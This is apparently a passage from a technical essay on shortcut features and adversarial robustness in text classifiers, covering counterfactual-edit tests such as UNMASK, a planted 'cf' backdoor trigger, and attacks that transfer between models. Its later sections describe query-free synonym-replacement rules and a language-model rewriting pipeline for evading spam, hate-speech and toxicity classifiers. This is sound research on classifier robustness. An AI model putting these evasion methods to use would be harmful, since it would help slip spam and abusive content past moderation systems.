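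The backdoor is a cleaner test but an easy one, because "cf" has no other use in the texts and the classifier learned to respond to it regardless of context. Natural shortcuts such as "film" have weak effects that overlap with those of many other words, so a method that always finds "cf" might still miss them. A harder test would make ordinary words slightly correlated with a label, confirm by swapping them that the classifier relies on them, and only then compute the attributions.

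## Editing a suspected feature out of the text

Researchers know the effect of a planted word such as "cf" because they put it there. For a naturally occurring pattern, the closest equivalent is a counterfactual edit, a small rewrite that removes the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's confidence in that label drops after the edit, it was relying on something that the edit removed. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this test, using one language model to suggest suspicious patterns and write the edits, and another to check the results. The main experiments used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI.

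### From a suggestion to a confirmed feature

One pattern, negation words in the hypothesis, illustrates the whole procedure.

1. Suggest patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI pairs without labels, 40 at a time, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. The negation rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "no", "never" and "didn't".
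2. Clean up the list. GPT-4o made 625 suggestions. After the system had repaired faulty code and merged duplicates, 172 remained.
3. Test for a link with a label. The system applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely so strong an association would be if pattern and label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 combinations, so about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of false discoveries. Each association also had to reappear in the 30% of the pairs held out for this purpose.
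4. Select ten patterns. The ranking gives equal weight to the strength of the association, the share of the label's texts that contain the pattern, and the share of texts with the pattern that have the label.
5. Screen for over-prediction. For negation, the system looked at pairs that are not contradictions and checked whether the classifier answered "contradiction" more often when a negation word was present. All ten patterns passed.
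6. Edit the texts. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern. The Python rule confirmed the removal, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new pair without knowing the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback.
7. Measure the change in the classifier's output.

In step 3, negation appeared in 31.6% of contradictions, and 53% of the pairs containing it were contradictions. Since the three labels were equally common, negation must have appeared in about 14% of the other pairs. The odds of finding negation are therefore 0.316/0.684, or 0.46, in contradictions and 0.14/0.86, or 0.16, in the other pairs. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, which Ravuru and Srivastava report as 2.86.

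In step 7, the change for each pair is

Δp = p(contradiction | edited pair) − p(contradiction | original pair).

A pattern counts as confirmed if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. For negation, the average over 421 pairs was −7.9 points. In the paper's example training runs, the p-value was about 0.00000002 for BERT and 0.00003 for RoBERTa. Both classifiers met the criteria in all three training runs.

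### Results on MNLI

Nine of the ten patterns met the criteria on BERT and six on RoBERTa.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average change on BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| The sentences share over half the words of the shorter one | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
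| Over 40% of all distinct words occur in both sentences | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
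| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio, yet neither classifier met the criteria for it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a classifier uses it. That is correct, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. BERT's average change was −7.4 points, almost the same as for negation in general, and the main difference is that the test had 27 pairs instead of 421. They calculate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only 34% of the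 time. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would have required about 80 pairs. Every pair with this pattern also contains a word from the negation list, so it would be odd if removing both had no effect.

RoBERTa's result for "there" or "is" followed by "no" is more convincing. Both classifiers received the same 78 edited pairs. BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by 6.8 points (t = −3.13), while RoBERTa's hardly changed (t = −0.11). Both had learned from data that contained the correlation, so the difference must lie in the classifiers. For the other two patterns confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's t-statistics were −1.67 and −1.38, so a small effect is still possible.

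### Why edits can separate reliance from correlation

Like PMI, an odds ratio describes only the dataset. The screening in step 5 also involves the classifier, but pairs with negation may differ from other pairs in topic, length or difficulty, and any of these could explain the extra errors. Editing a pair lets us compare two versions of it, so most of these differences cancel out.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, kept the suspected feature and edited the text around it. They chose sentence pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, left the hypothesis unchanged, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A classifier that relied only on artifacts in the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. They found that RoBERTa could use the new context to override the artifacts.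 A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has to use artifacts, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how a classifier that sees both sentences behaves. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some classifiers do rely on such artifacts, depending on the task and the data.

Removing a suspected feature measures a different kind of reliance than keeping it and changing the rest of the text. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) define a word's necessity as how often replacing it changes the prediction, and its sufficiency as how often the prediction stays the same when only the other words change. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should give "women" high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate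 speech, but low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful. A classifier that gives the word high sufficiency will probably flag harmless sentences about women.

Sufficiency is harder to test, because changing the rest of the text brings in new features. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* compares two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but the first does not entail the second. RoBERTa-large classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from MNLI, but only 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. The HANS pairs also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

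### What else changes with the edit

Ravuru and Srivastava had a graduate-level reviewer check 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The edits preserved the correct label in 94 cases (45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments) and removed the pattern in 98. The five MNLI edits that did not preserve the label were borderline cases in which the edit softened the claim, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely".

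Even a few such cases matter when the measured effects are small. If one edit in ten changed the correct label from contradiction to neutral, a perfect classifier would lose about ten points on average, more than the 7.9 measured for negation. RoBERTa's results provide a partial check, because if many of the 78 edits discussed above had changed the correct label, RoBERTa should have reacted to them too. This check doesn't work for the six patterns that affected both classifiers.

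An edit can also leave part of the suspected feature in place. In an example from the paper, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because no one knows this construction style. In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The rule now returns false, because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". But "cannot" is still a negation, and BERT may well react to it, so the test could understate the classifier's reliance on negation.

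Other edits have to change much more than the pattern. In 88.5% of entailment pairs, the two sentences share more than two words, counting words like "the" and "a". To remove this pattern, GPT-4o must rewrite a pair until its sentences share at most two words. The new pair is harder to classify because the classifier has to recognise paraphrases throughout. The 15-point fall, the largest in the table, may be partly due to this added difficulty.

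By default, GPT-4o also removed all the suspected patterns it found in a text at once. In the temple example, one rewrite removed four of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured change as an upper bound on the effect of a single pattern. On CivilComments, they ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the rest. Removing interjections along with any other suspected patterns had lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect.

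More recent methods try to control such side effects. In an example from *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), an edit changes "mushy" to "firm" in a sentence about a bright orange papaya. The method then checks whether other listed properties, such as the colour, have also changed, and rejects the edit if too many have. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that some side effects should be allowed. If an edit changes a patient's disease, for example, the symptoms should change too, but the patient's age, which affects the risk of disease, should stay the same.

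The procedure also cannot find a feature that nobody can write as a rule, such as a topic or a style. GPT-4o's suggestions depend on its training data, which very probably included papers on negation and word overlap in this kind of dataset. Finding these patterns again is therefore a weaker test of discovery than finding new ones would be.

### Using the patterns to retrain a toxicity classifier

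On CivilComments, the system again selected ten patterns, and both classifiers met the criteria for all ten in the joint test. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to reduce the classifier's bias. They divided the training comments by label and by whether a pattern was present, took equal numbers from each group, and retrained only the network's last layer on them.

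They measured success by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where it is lowest. The dataset marks mentions of eight identities, such as Christian, Muslim and female. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic makes 16 groups. The table compares patterns from different sources, using the same retraining method on BERT and averaging over three runs.

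| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| High-PMI words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model suggestions without statistical tests | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, whereas UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identities. Since the identities define the groups, a list that includes identity words has an advantage on this measure.

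The comparison is good evidence for the method of finding patterns, but weaker evidence for the counterfactual test. Worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with the nine patterns that also passed the stricter test on BERT, and 70.7% with all ten. The standard deviations between runs were 1.9 and 2.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the retraining method. With another method, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the suspected patterns, UNMASK reached 66.0% and the PMI words 69.3%.

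### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on SST-2 and IMDB. For each dataset, it selected ten word patterns that predict sentiment, and nearly all of them were ordinary words of praise or criticism. One IMDB pattern was the presence of "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible", and 84% of reviews containing any of these words were negative. Five of the ten SST-2 patterns and eight of the ten IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and none met the criteria on BERT. The average changes were −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

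Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result. They argue that a test for shortcuts should not flag sentiment words, because these words correlate with the label by being what the task measures. But the test measures whether the classifier's confidence falls when a word is removed and the label stays the same, not whether the word belongs to the task. If BERT uses "terrible" as a sign of a bad review, as any reader would, removing the word should lower its confidence unless other cues in the text make up for it.

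An edited review in this experiment has to remain negative, so other words in it almost always express the criticism. GPT-4o was prompted not to swap in a synonym, but a one-sentence review without "terrible" needs another unfavourable expression, and a long IMDB review probably contains several already. If BERT responds just as strongly to those expressions, its output hardly changes, however much it relied on "terrible" in the original. The null result therefore shows that the word is replaceable, but BERT may still have relied on it.

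The toxicity results support this reading. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" signal toxicity much as "terrible" signals a negative review, and a person would take them into account too. Yet removing them, along with the other suspected patterns, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect of all. BERT apparently failed to recognise toxicity expressed without those words. If the test simply gave a null result for words that belong to the task, it should have given one here too.

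Another result makes it unlikely that BERT ignores the information the sentiment words carry. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the eight IMDB patterns, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They describe erasing directions as a much coarser intervention than removing words, because it damages the representation of sentiment as a whole.

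The replacement word determines what such a test can detect. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* defines necessity using random words that fit the context, and these often change the label. If the replacements were all synonyms, even a word that determines the label would seem unnecessary. Balkır and colleagues took their replacements from a language model trained only on non-hateful text, so that the replacements would not restore the hateful meaning. A similar test for sentiment would replace "terrible" with a neutral word such as "long" and have people label the new review. The label would sometimes change, so the test would measure whether the classifier uses the word but not whether the word is a shortcut.

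### Average and worst-case effects

Even if a classifier's output hardly changes under an average edit, an adversary may be able to find one that changes it completely. The two quantities are

average effect = E[ p(y | x̃) − p(y | x) ],

worst-case effect = E[ min over x′ in Δ(x) of p(y | x′) − p(y | x) ],

where x̃ is an edit chosen without regard to the classifier's answer, and Δ(x) is again the perturbation set. UNMASK estimates the first. The definition of a non-robust feature depends on the worst case.

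Suppose a classifier gives a review log-odds of 3 for "positive", a probability of about 95%. Each word has ten synonyms; nine have no effect and one lowers the log-odds by 0.5. Replacing one word with a random synonym lowers the probability by 0.3 points on average, about as much as the edits to SST-2 did. Replacing seven words at random lowers it by about 2 points. But an adversary who picks the worst synonym for each of the seven lowers the log-odds to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, which changes the predicted label to "negative".

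Experiments with synonyms show a similar contrast. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, edited 1,000 AG News texts that a convolutional network had classified correctly. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they blanked out a random 40% of the words, and also stayed high when they replaced random words with synonyms. When Jin and colleagues attacked the same type of network on AG News with TextFooler, which selects synonyms for their effect on the classifier, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 1.5%, although the attack changed only 15.2% of the words.

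Random changes can undo an attack. Blanking out 40% of the words in TextFooler's adversarial examples restored the correct answer in half of them, and replacing words with random synonyms restored it in more. Wang, Xiong and He built a detector that uses this effect. It makes 25 copies of a text with random synonyms, adds up the classifier's outputs for them, and flags the text as attacked if the combined answer differs from the classifier's answer for the original text. Successful attacks seem to depend on particular combinations of words, which an edit chosen without regard to the classifier is unlikely to produce.

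BERT shows the same contrast on IMDB, where UNMASK's edits lowered its confidence by 0.67 points on average, while TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. Some of TextFooler's edits probably changed the correct label, and the two groups trained their classifiers separately, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. So the lack of an average effect is not evidence that a classifier would withstand an attack.

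An average can also hide large effects on individual texts. For negation on BERT, the average change over 421 pairs was −7.9 points. Together with the t-statistic, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, so some pairs must have changed far more than the average. To estimate the worst case, researchers would have to generate many edits of each text, have people confirm the labels, and keep the edit that most lowers the classifier's confidence.

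### Edits written by people

Before language models could write such edits reliably, researchers paid people to write them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit IMDB reviews to reverse their sentiment without making unnecessary changes. The workers also revised SNLI pairs to fit a different label. Revising a review took about five minutes, each revision cost $0.65, and the whole study cost about $10,800.

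These edits change the label and leave the suspected features alone, whereas UNMASK's edits do the reverse. A worker who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to remove the word "horror", so a classifier that treats the word as a sign of a negative review will tend to get the revised review wrong. The table shows accuracy on original and revised reviews for classifiers trained on 3,400 reviews each. The mixed set is half originals and half revisions.

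| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (SVM) | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear model (SVM) | Mixed | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Recurrent network | Originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Recurrent network | Mixed | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | Mixed | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear model's weights show part of the cause. The model gave negative weights to "horror" and "script" and positive weights to "romantic" and "lives". In the mixed set, these words appear equally often with both labels, so they no longer predict the label. Such words don't account for every error on the revised reviews, though. Some workers reversed a verdict by adding sarcastic quotation marks or by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". A linear model that adds up word weights can hardly represent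 these changes, even if it ignores "horror".

On SNLI, BERT trained on the full dataset scored 90.4% on original pairs and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. A recurrent network given only the hypothesis fell from 69.0% to 15.4%. BERT must therefore have used the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger found for RoBERTa, but its 36-point drop suggests that it did not use the premise well enough.

However, people's edits have patterns of their own. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) sorted the SNLI revisions by type, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word or changing a number, then trained RoBERTa on one type at a time and tested it on the others. Trained on insertions, it classified 79.3% of new insertions correctly, compared with 74.9% when trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. On pairs revised by changing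 a negation, the model trained on insertions scored only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the one trained on ordinary data.

They explain this with a linear model that has several genuine features and some spurious ones. If the edits change all the genuine features, training on them teaches the model to ignore the spurious ones. If the edits change only some of the genuine features, the unchanged ones appear with both labels, as "horror" did, and the model learns to neglect them too. In one version of their model, the edited data do more harm than good if the edits cover less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

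The revisions also strengthened the association between negation and contradiction that Gururangan and colleagues had found in SNLI. Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on MNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions. It scored 55.7% after training on the revised data and 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports that training on revised data had no advantage over training on the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples.

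Ravuru and Srivastava cite this problem as one reason they use their edits only to test classifiers and not to train them. This keeps a classifier from learning GPT-4o's habits, but those habits can still affect the measurements. If GPT-4o usually replaces "no one knows" with "unknown", the test measures how BERT responds to that rewording, and people might have chosen others. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, two workers revising the same review agreed on only about a quarter of the places they changed.

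## Transfer of adversarial examples between models

An edit that changes one classifier's prediction may exploit something that many classifiers learn from the same data, or only a quirk of that classifier. To help tell the two apart, researchers test the edited text on a second classifier that wasn't used to create the edit. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made against one model that another model also misclassifies.

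Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to shared features. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so an edit that reverses one should mislead both models. If two classifiers have learned that "film" goes with praise, replacing it with "movie" lowers the positive score from both, even if the attacker tested only one. A weakness that comes from one network's random starting weights should not affect the other.

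Nakkiran's blind-spot examples for images fit this argument, since they hardly ever fooled new networks, and a new model trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this result strengthens the link between transfer and learnable features. It also fit the trend they had already found between the two.

A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because both models may still be vulnerable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a hypothetical example of two vulnerable models that each see a different part of the input. An attack on one would not affect the other, but an attack on a third model that sees the whole input could fool both. The paper also describes a dataset on which two models had different weaknesses, so fooling both required combining two perturbations.

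### Other reasons for transfer

Models can share a weakness without having learned it from the task's data. A word-based network has a fixed vocabulary and turns every word outside it into the same "unknown" marker. Replacing a word with a rare synonym outside the vocabulary therefore amounts to erasing the word for every network that uses that vocabulary. Networks that start from the same pretrained embeddings may share any errors in them, and two classifiers built on the same pretrained language model have most of their weights in common before they are trained on labelled examples.

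An edit may also change the text's correct label, in which case every competent classifier will change its prediction. The measured transfer rate will then be almost 100%, even though the new predictions are correct. A very high transfer rate is therefore a reason to check whether the edits changed the correct labels.

Even when the label stays the same, the feature involved may be robust. Springer and colleagues used the overlap between robust and non-robust features in image classifiers to design attacks that transfer well. In text, an edit could fool several classifiers by weakening ordinary evidence of sentiment that each of them uses.

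### Sixty-three classifiers compared

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tried to separate these influences. They trained 63 classifiers on AG News and MR. Sixty were convolutional networks (CNNs) or recurrent networks (LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs), which differed in their number of layers and in whether they read words, characters or both. Those that read only words started from random embeddings or one of three pretrained sets, and those that read both used ELMo, a pretrained network. The other three were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

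They attacked 1,000 test texts with PWWS and with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of altered texts over many rounds. Both attacks used synonyms from WordNet. For each classifier, they randomly chose 500 successful adversarial examples and ran them through the other classifiers.

Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the examples. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained each classifier twice from different random starts and used the transfer rate between the two copies as its base rate. Suppose the base rate is 90% for model A and 60% for model B, and examples made on model C fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. C's examples fool A more often, but they fall 20 points short of A's base rate and only 10 points short of B's.

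The table shows how far transfer fell below the base rate, in percentage points, when the two models differed in a single factor.

| Factor that differed | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

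The order is the same in every column, but the differences under the genetic attack are very small. That attack also succeeded more often, so its edits may change the text enough to fool most models regardless of how they differ. The ranking is therefore well supported only for PWWS.

Tokenisation is also confounded with pretraining, because only the networks that read both words and characters used ELMo. A more detailed breakdown for PWWS on AG News helps to separate the two. Each row shows where the examples came from, and each column shows how often they fooled one type of target model.

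| Attacked network | Words, random embeddings | Words, GloVe embeddings | Characters | ELMo | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random embeddings | 45.7% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Words, GloVe embeddings | 48.1% | 50.3% | 21.9% | 33.6% | 17.4% |
| Characters | 26.1% | 23.3% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 40.6% | 37.9% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT family | 34.8% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

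Shared embeddings explain little of the transfer between word-based networks. Adversarial examples made on networks with pretrained GloVe embeddings fooled networks with random embeddings 48.1% of the time. Examples made on other networks with random embeddings fooled them slightly less often.

Shared pretraining seems to matter more than similar design. The ELMo networks all contain the same pretrained component and have the highest transfer rate in the table, 67.9%. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT have similar designs but were pretrained separately, and their rate is 39.6%.

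The large drop in transfer between word-based and character-based networks may come partly from the "unknown" marker that replaces words outside a word-based network's vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues took a headline that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings" and measured how much each of eight synonyms for "storage" lowered the log-probability of the correct topic. In each of the twelve word-based networks they show, "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing" had identical scores, most likely because all five were replaced by the marker. The character-based networks gave them different scores. Examples that use such words would transfer well between word-based networks and poorly to character-based ones, even if the networks had learned nothing about those words.

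### What a failed transfer means

Averaged over all pairs, 44.8% of the adversarial examples made on one LSTM also fooled another, and 19.0% fooled a member of the BERT family. The LSTM average includes pairs that process their input differently. Transfer was more common between similar models. Examples made on a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with pretrained fastText embeddings fooled a retrained copy of that model 69% of the time. The rate was 54% for a version with four layers, 44% for a CNN with the same embeddings and number of layers as the original model, and 26% for a character-based version.

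The second network differed from the first only in its random start, yet 31% of the examples failed to fool it. Some of them probably exploited blind spots specific to the first network, but an example can also fail when both networks rely on the same words. PWWS stops as soon as the first network's answer changes, which leaves the text only just past that network's decision boundary. Suppose both networks start with log-odds of 2.0 for the correct label. Three replacements lower the first network's log-odds by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, to −0.1, and the attack stops. If the same replacements lower the second network's log-odds by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, it ends at 0.2 and still gives the right answer, although its probability for the correct label has fallen from 88% to 55%. Measuring this change in probability, as Crawford and colleagues did with images, would reveal that both networks rely on the same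 words even when the example doesn't transfer.

The transfer rate can also overstate how well adversarial examples transfer. Yuan and colleagues count every adversarial example that the target model misclassifies, including those whose original text the model would have misclassified anyway. A low rate such as 19% may therefore include some ordinary errors.

Transfer was also uneven between architectures. Examples made on the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, nearly twice the rate in the other direction. The number of features that two models share is the same in both directions, so the difference must involve how strongly each model depends on them. Yuan and colleagues observed that BERT and its relatives rely on more words, so changing a few keywords does less damage. Pretraining may also contribute, since BERT was first trained to fill in missing words, and Li and colleagues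 found in 2023 that adversarial images hardly transfer between models trained with different objectives. But BERT also splits text differently from an LSTM, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of text splitting.

A single successful attack is weak evidence about the dataset. The evidence is stronger if the same edit also works on models with different tokenisation and pretraining.

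### From attacks to replacement rules

To find edits that transfer to many models, Yuan and colleagues attacked the average output of several networks. An edit that affects only one network barely changes the average, so the search favours words that affect most of them. They used a genetic algorithm to choose which networks to combine, and the gains levelled off after about six networks. Wallace and colleagues similarly averaged over many texts, and their trigger "nobody" fooled a held-out SNLI network almost every time.

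They then distilled the group's behaviour into word replacement rules, each consisting of a label, a word and a substitute.

1. Take every training text and every word in it that has a permitted synonym.
2. Make the replacement and run the group of networks on both versions.
3. Add the fall in the correct label's score to the rise in the scores of all the other labels.
4. Average the result over all training texts with that label in which the replacement is possible. This average is the rule's salience.

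In symbols, if g_z(x) is the group's score for label z before conversion to a probability, and x̂ is the text after the replacement, then

salience(y, w → ŵ) = average of [ g_y(x) − g_y(x̂) + Σ over z ≠ y of ( g_z(x̂) − g_z(x) ) ].

One of the published rules replaces "routine" with "everyday" in negative reviews. Suppose the group scores "a routine thriller" 1.2 for negative and −0.8 for positive, and scores "an everyday thriller" 0.5 for negative and 0.1 for positive. The negative score falls by 0.7 and the positive score rises by 0.9, for a total of 1.6. If the only other negative review containing "routine" has a total of 0.8, the salience is 1.2.

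A program attacks a new text without querying the target model. It looks up the rules for the text's correct label and applies them in descending order of salience until it has changed a set share of the words.

### Rules from networks and rules from word counts

Yuan and colleagues also built rules from PMI alone. The salience of each rule is the fall in PMI with the correct label plus the rise in PMI with the other labels. In their data, replacing "routine" with "everyday" lowers the PMI with "negative" from 6.400 to 0 and raises the PMI with "positive" from 2.230 to 6.478, so the salience is 6.400 + 4.248 = 10.648.

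The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when each method could change up to 30% of the words. Neither set of rules needed queries to the target, while PWWS used an average of 176 queries per text on AG News and 98 on MR.

| Dataset | Target | Rules from six networks | Rules from PMI | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | All 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
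| AG News | BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR | All 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR | BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

The rules from the networks did as well as PWWS on AG News and also worked on types of network outside the original 63. Yuan and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure on SNLI and fooled ESIM, DA and the pretrained model XLNet between 68% and 74% of the time. TextFooler achieved almost the same rates using about 24 queries to each target per example.

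On MR, the PMI rules, which are made from word counts, were 90% as successful as the rules from the networks. This suggests that much of the shared weakness comes from associations between single words and labels in the training data. On AG News, the PMI rules were less than 60% as successful. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' scores, which also reflect the context of a replacement and how networks process text. The effect of the "unknown" marker would be one example.

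The 39.6% is not a reliable measure of the part due to data bias, nor are the remaining 29.4 points a reliable measure of the part due to model behaviour. The PMI rules may do badly partly because PMI is a poor estimate of association for rare words, and smoothed counts might close some of the gap. Other successes may have nothing to do with bias, because replacing up to 30% of the words can damage a text whichever synonyms the program picks. The comparison does not include random synonyms. In the control by Jin and colleagues, changing 22% of the words at random positions made BERT misclassify about 14% of the AG News texts it had classified correctly. That experiment used different replacements and fewer edits, but it suggests that PMI rules, at 19.7% on BERT, may do only a little better than random edits.

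### Rare words in the published rules

The paper lists ten rules for MR with their PMI values, many of which are either 0 or 6.478. The scale differs from the one introduced in the first section, where PMI cannot exceed 1 if the two labels are equally common. Nearly all the values fit the formula 6.478 + log₂ p, where p is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, with a value of 0 when p is 0. Under this formula, the maximum of 6.478 means that a word occurred with only one label.

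This makes it possible to estimate how often some of the words occurred. "Harrowing" has a value of 6.256 for positive and 3.671 for negative, which correspond to shares of 86% and 14%, or six sevenths and one seventh, so the word may have occurred only seven times. The values for "routine" fit 18 negative occurrences out of 19, and those for "mediocre" fit 20 out of 21. The true counts could also be multiples of these numbers.

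Of the 20 words in the ten rules, 11 occurred with only one label, including "web", "network", "toilet", "bathroom" and "everyday". PMI gives a word that occurs once the same value as one that occurs a thousand times, always with the same label, so "web" → "network" gets the highest possible salience, 12.956, while "average" → "mediocre" gets 5.059. A few reviews could be enough to produce the "web" → "network" rule. As with the rare trigger words found on SST-2, the cause may be an accident of sampling, which all 63 classifiers could have learned from the same training set.

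The rule replaces "glorious" with "splendiferous", which has a value of 0 for both labels, so it probably never occurred in the training data. In that case, the word-based networks treated it as an unknown word, and the rule works by removing a word of praise.

Several rules also change the meaning. Replacing "average" with "mediocre" turns an unremarkable film into a disappointing one, so a classifier that rates the review less favourably afterwards is correct. Replacing "excruciating" with "harrowing" has the same problem, because critics often use "harrowing" to praise a serious drama. The better candidates for non-robust features are the replacement of "flaws" with "flaw", which changes only the grammar, and of "excellent" with "splendid", which swaps one word of praise for another.

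For news topics, the replacements are often clumsy but leave the topic clear. Three AG News examples fooled all 63 classifiers. One changes "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush", and another changes "Nortel Networks Corp." to "Nortel Web Corp." in a story about job cuts. A reader would still recognise the Nortel story as business news, so these examples are stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the sentiment rules are.

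### Language models as classifiers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that adversarial examples still transfer between language models, although usually only a minority do once those with edits that may change the label are removed. None of these studies changes one factor at a time and compares the result with a retrained copy of the same model, so the ranking of factors that put tokenisation first remains untested on newer models.

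The highest transfer rates come from attacks that rewrite whole texts. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used one language model to explain the target's answer, a second to plan an attack, a third to rewrite the text and a fourth to check that the meaning was similar. They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, then tried the successful rewrites on other classifiers. Between 68% and 100% of these rewrites transferred, depending on the task and the model attacked.

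These figures are far higher than those for word substitutions, but they are weak evidence of shared non-robust features. Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewrites and found that hateful and toxic messages had become less aggressive, and that spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. If a rewrite removes the hatred from a message, classifiers that label it harmless are correct, whether or not they share non-robust features.

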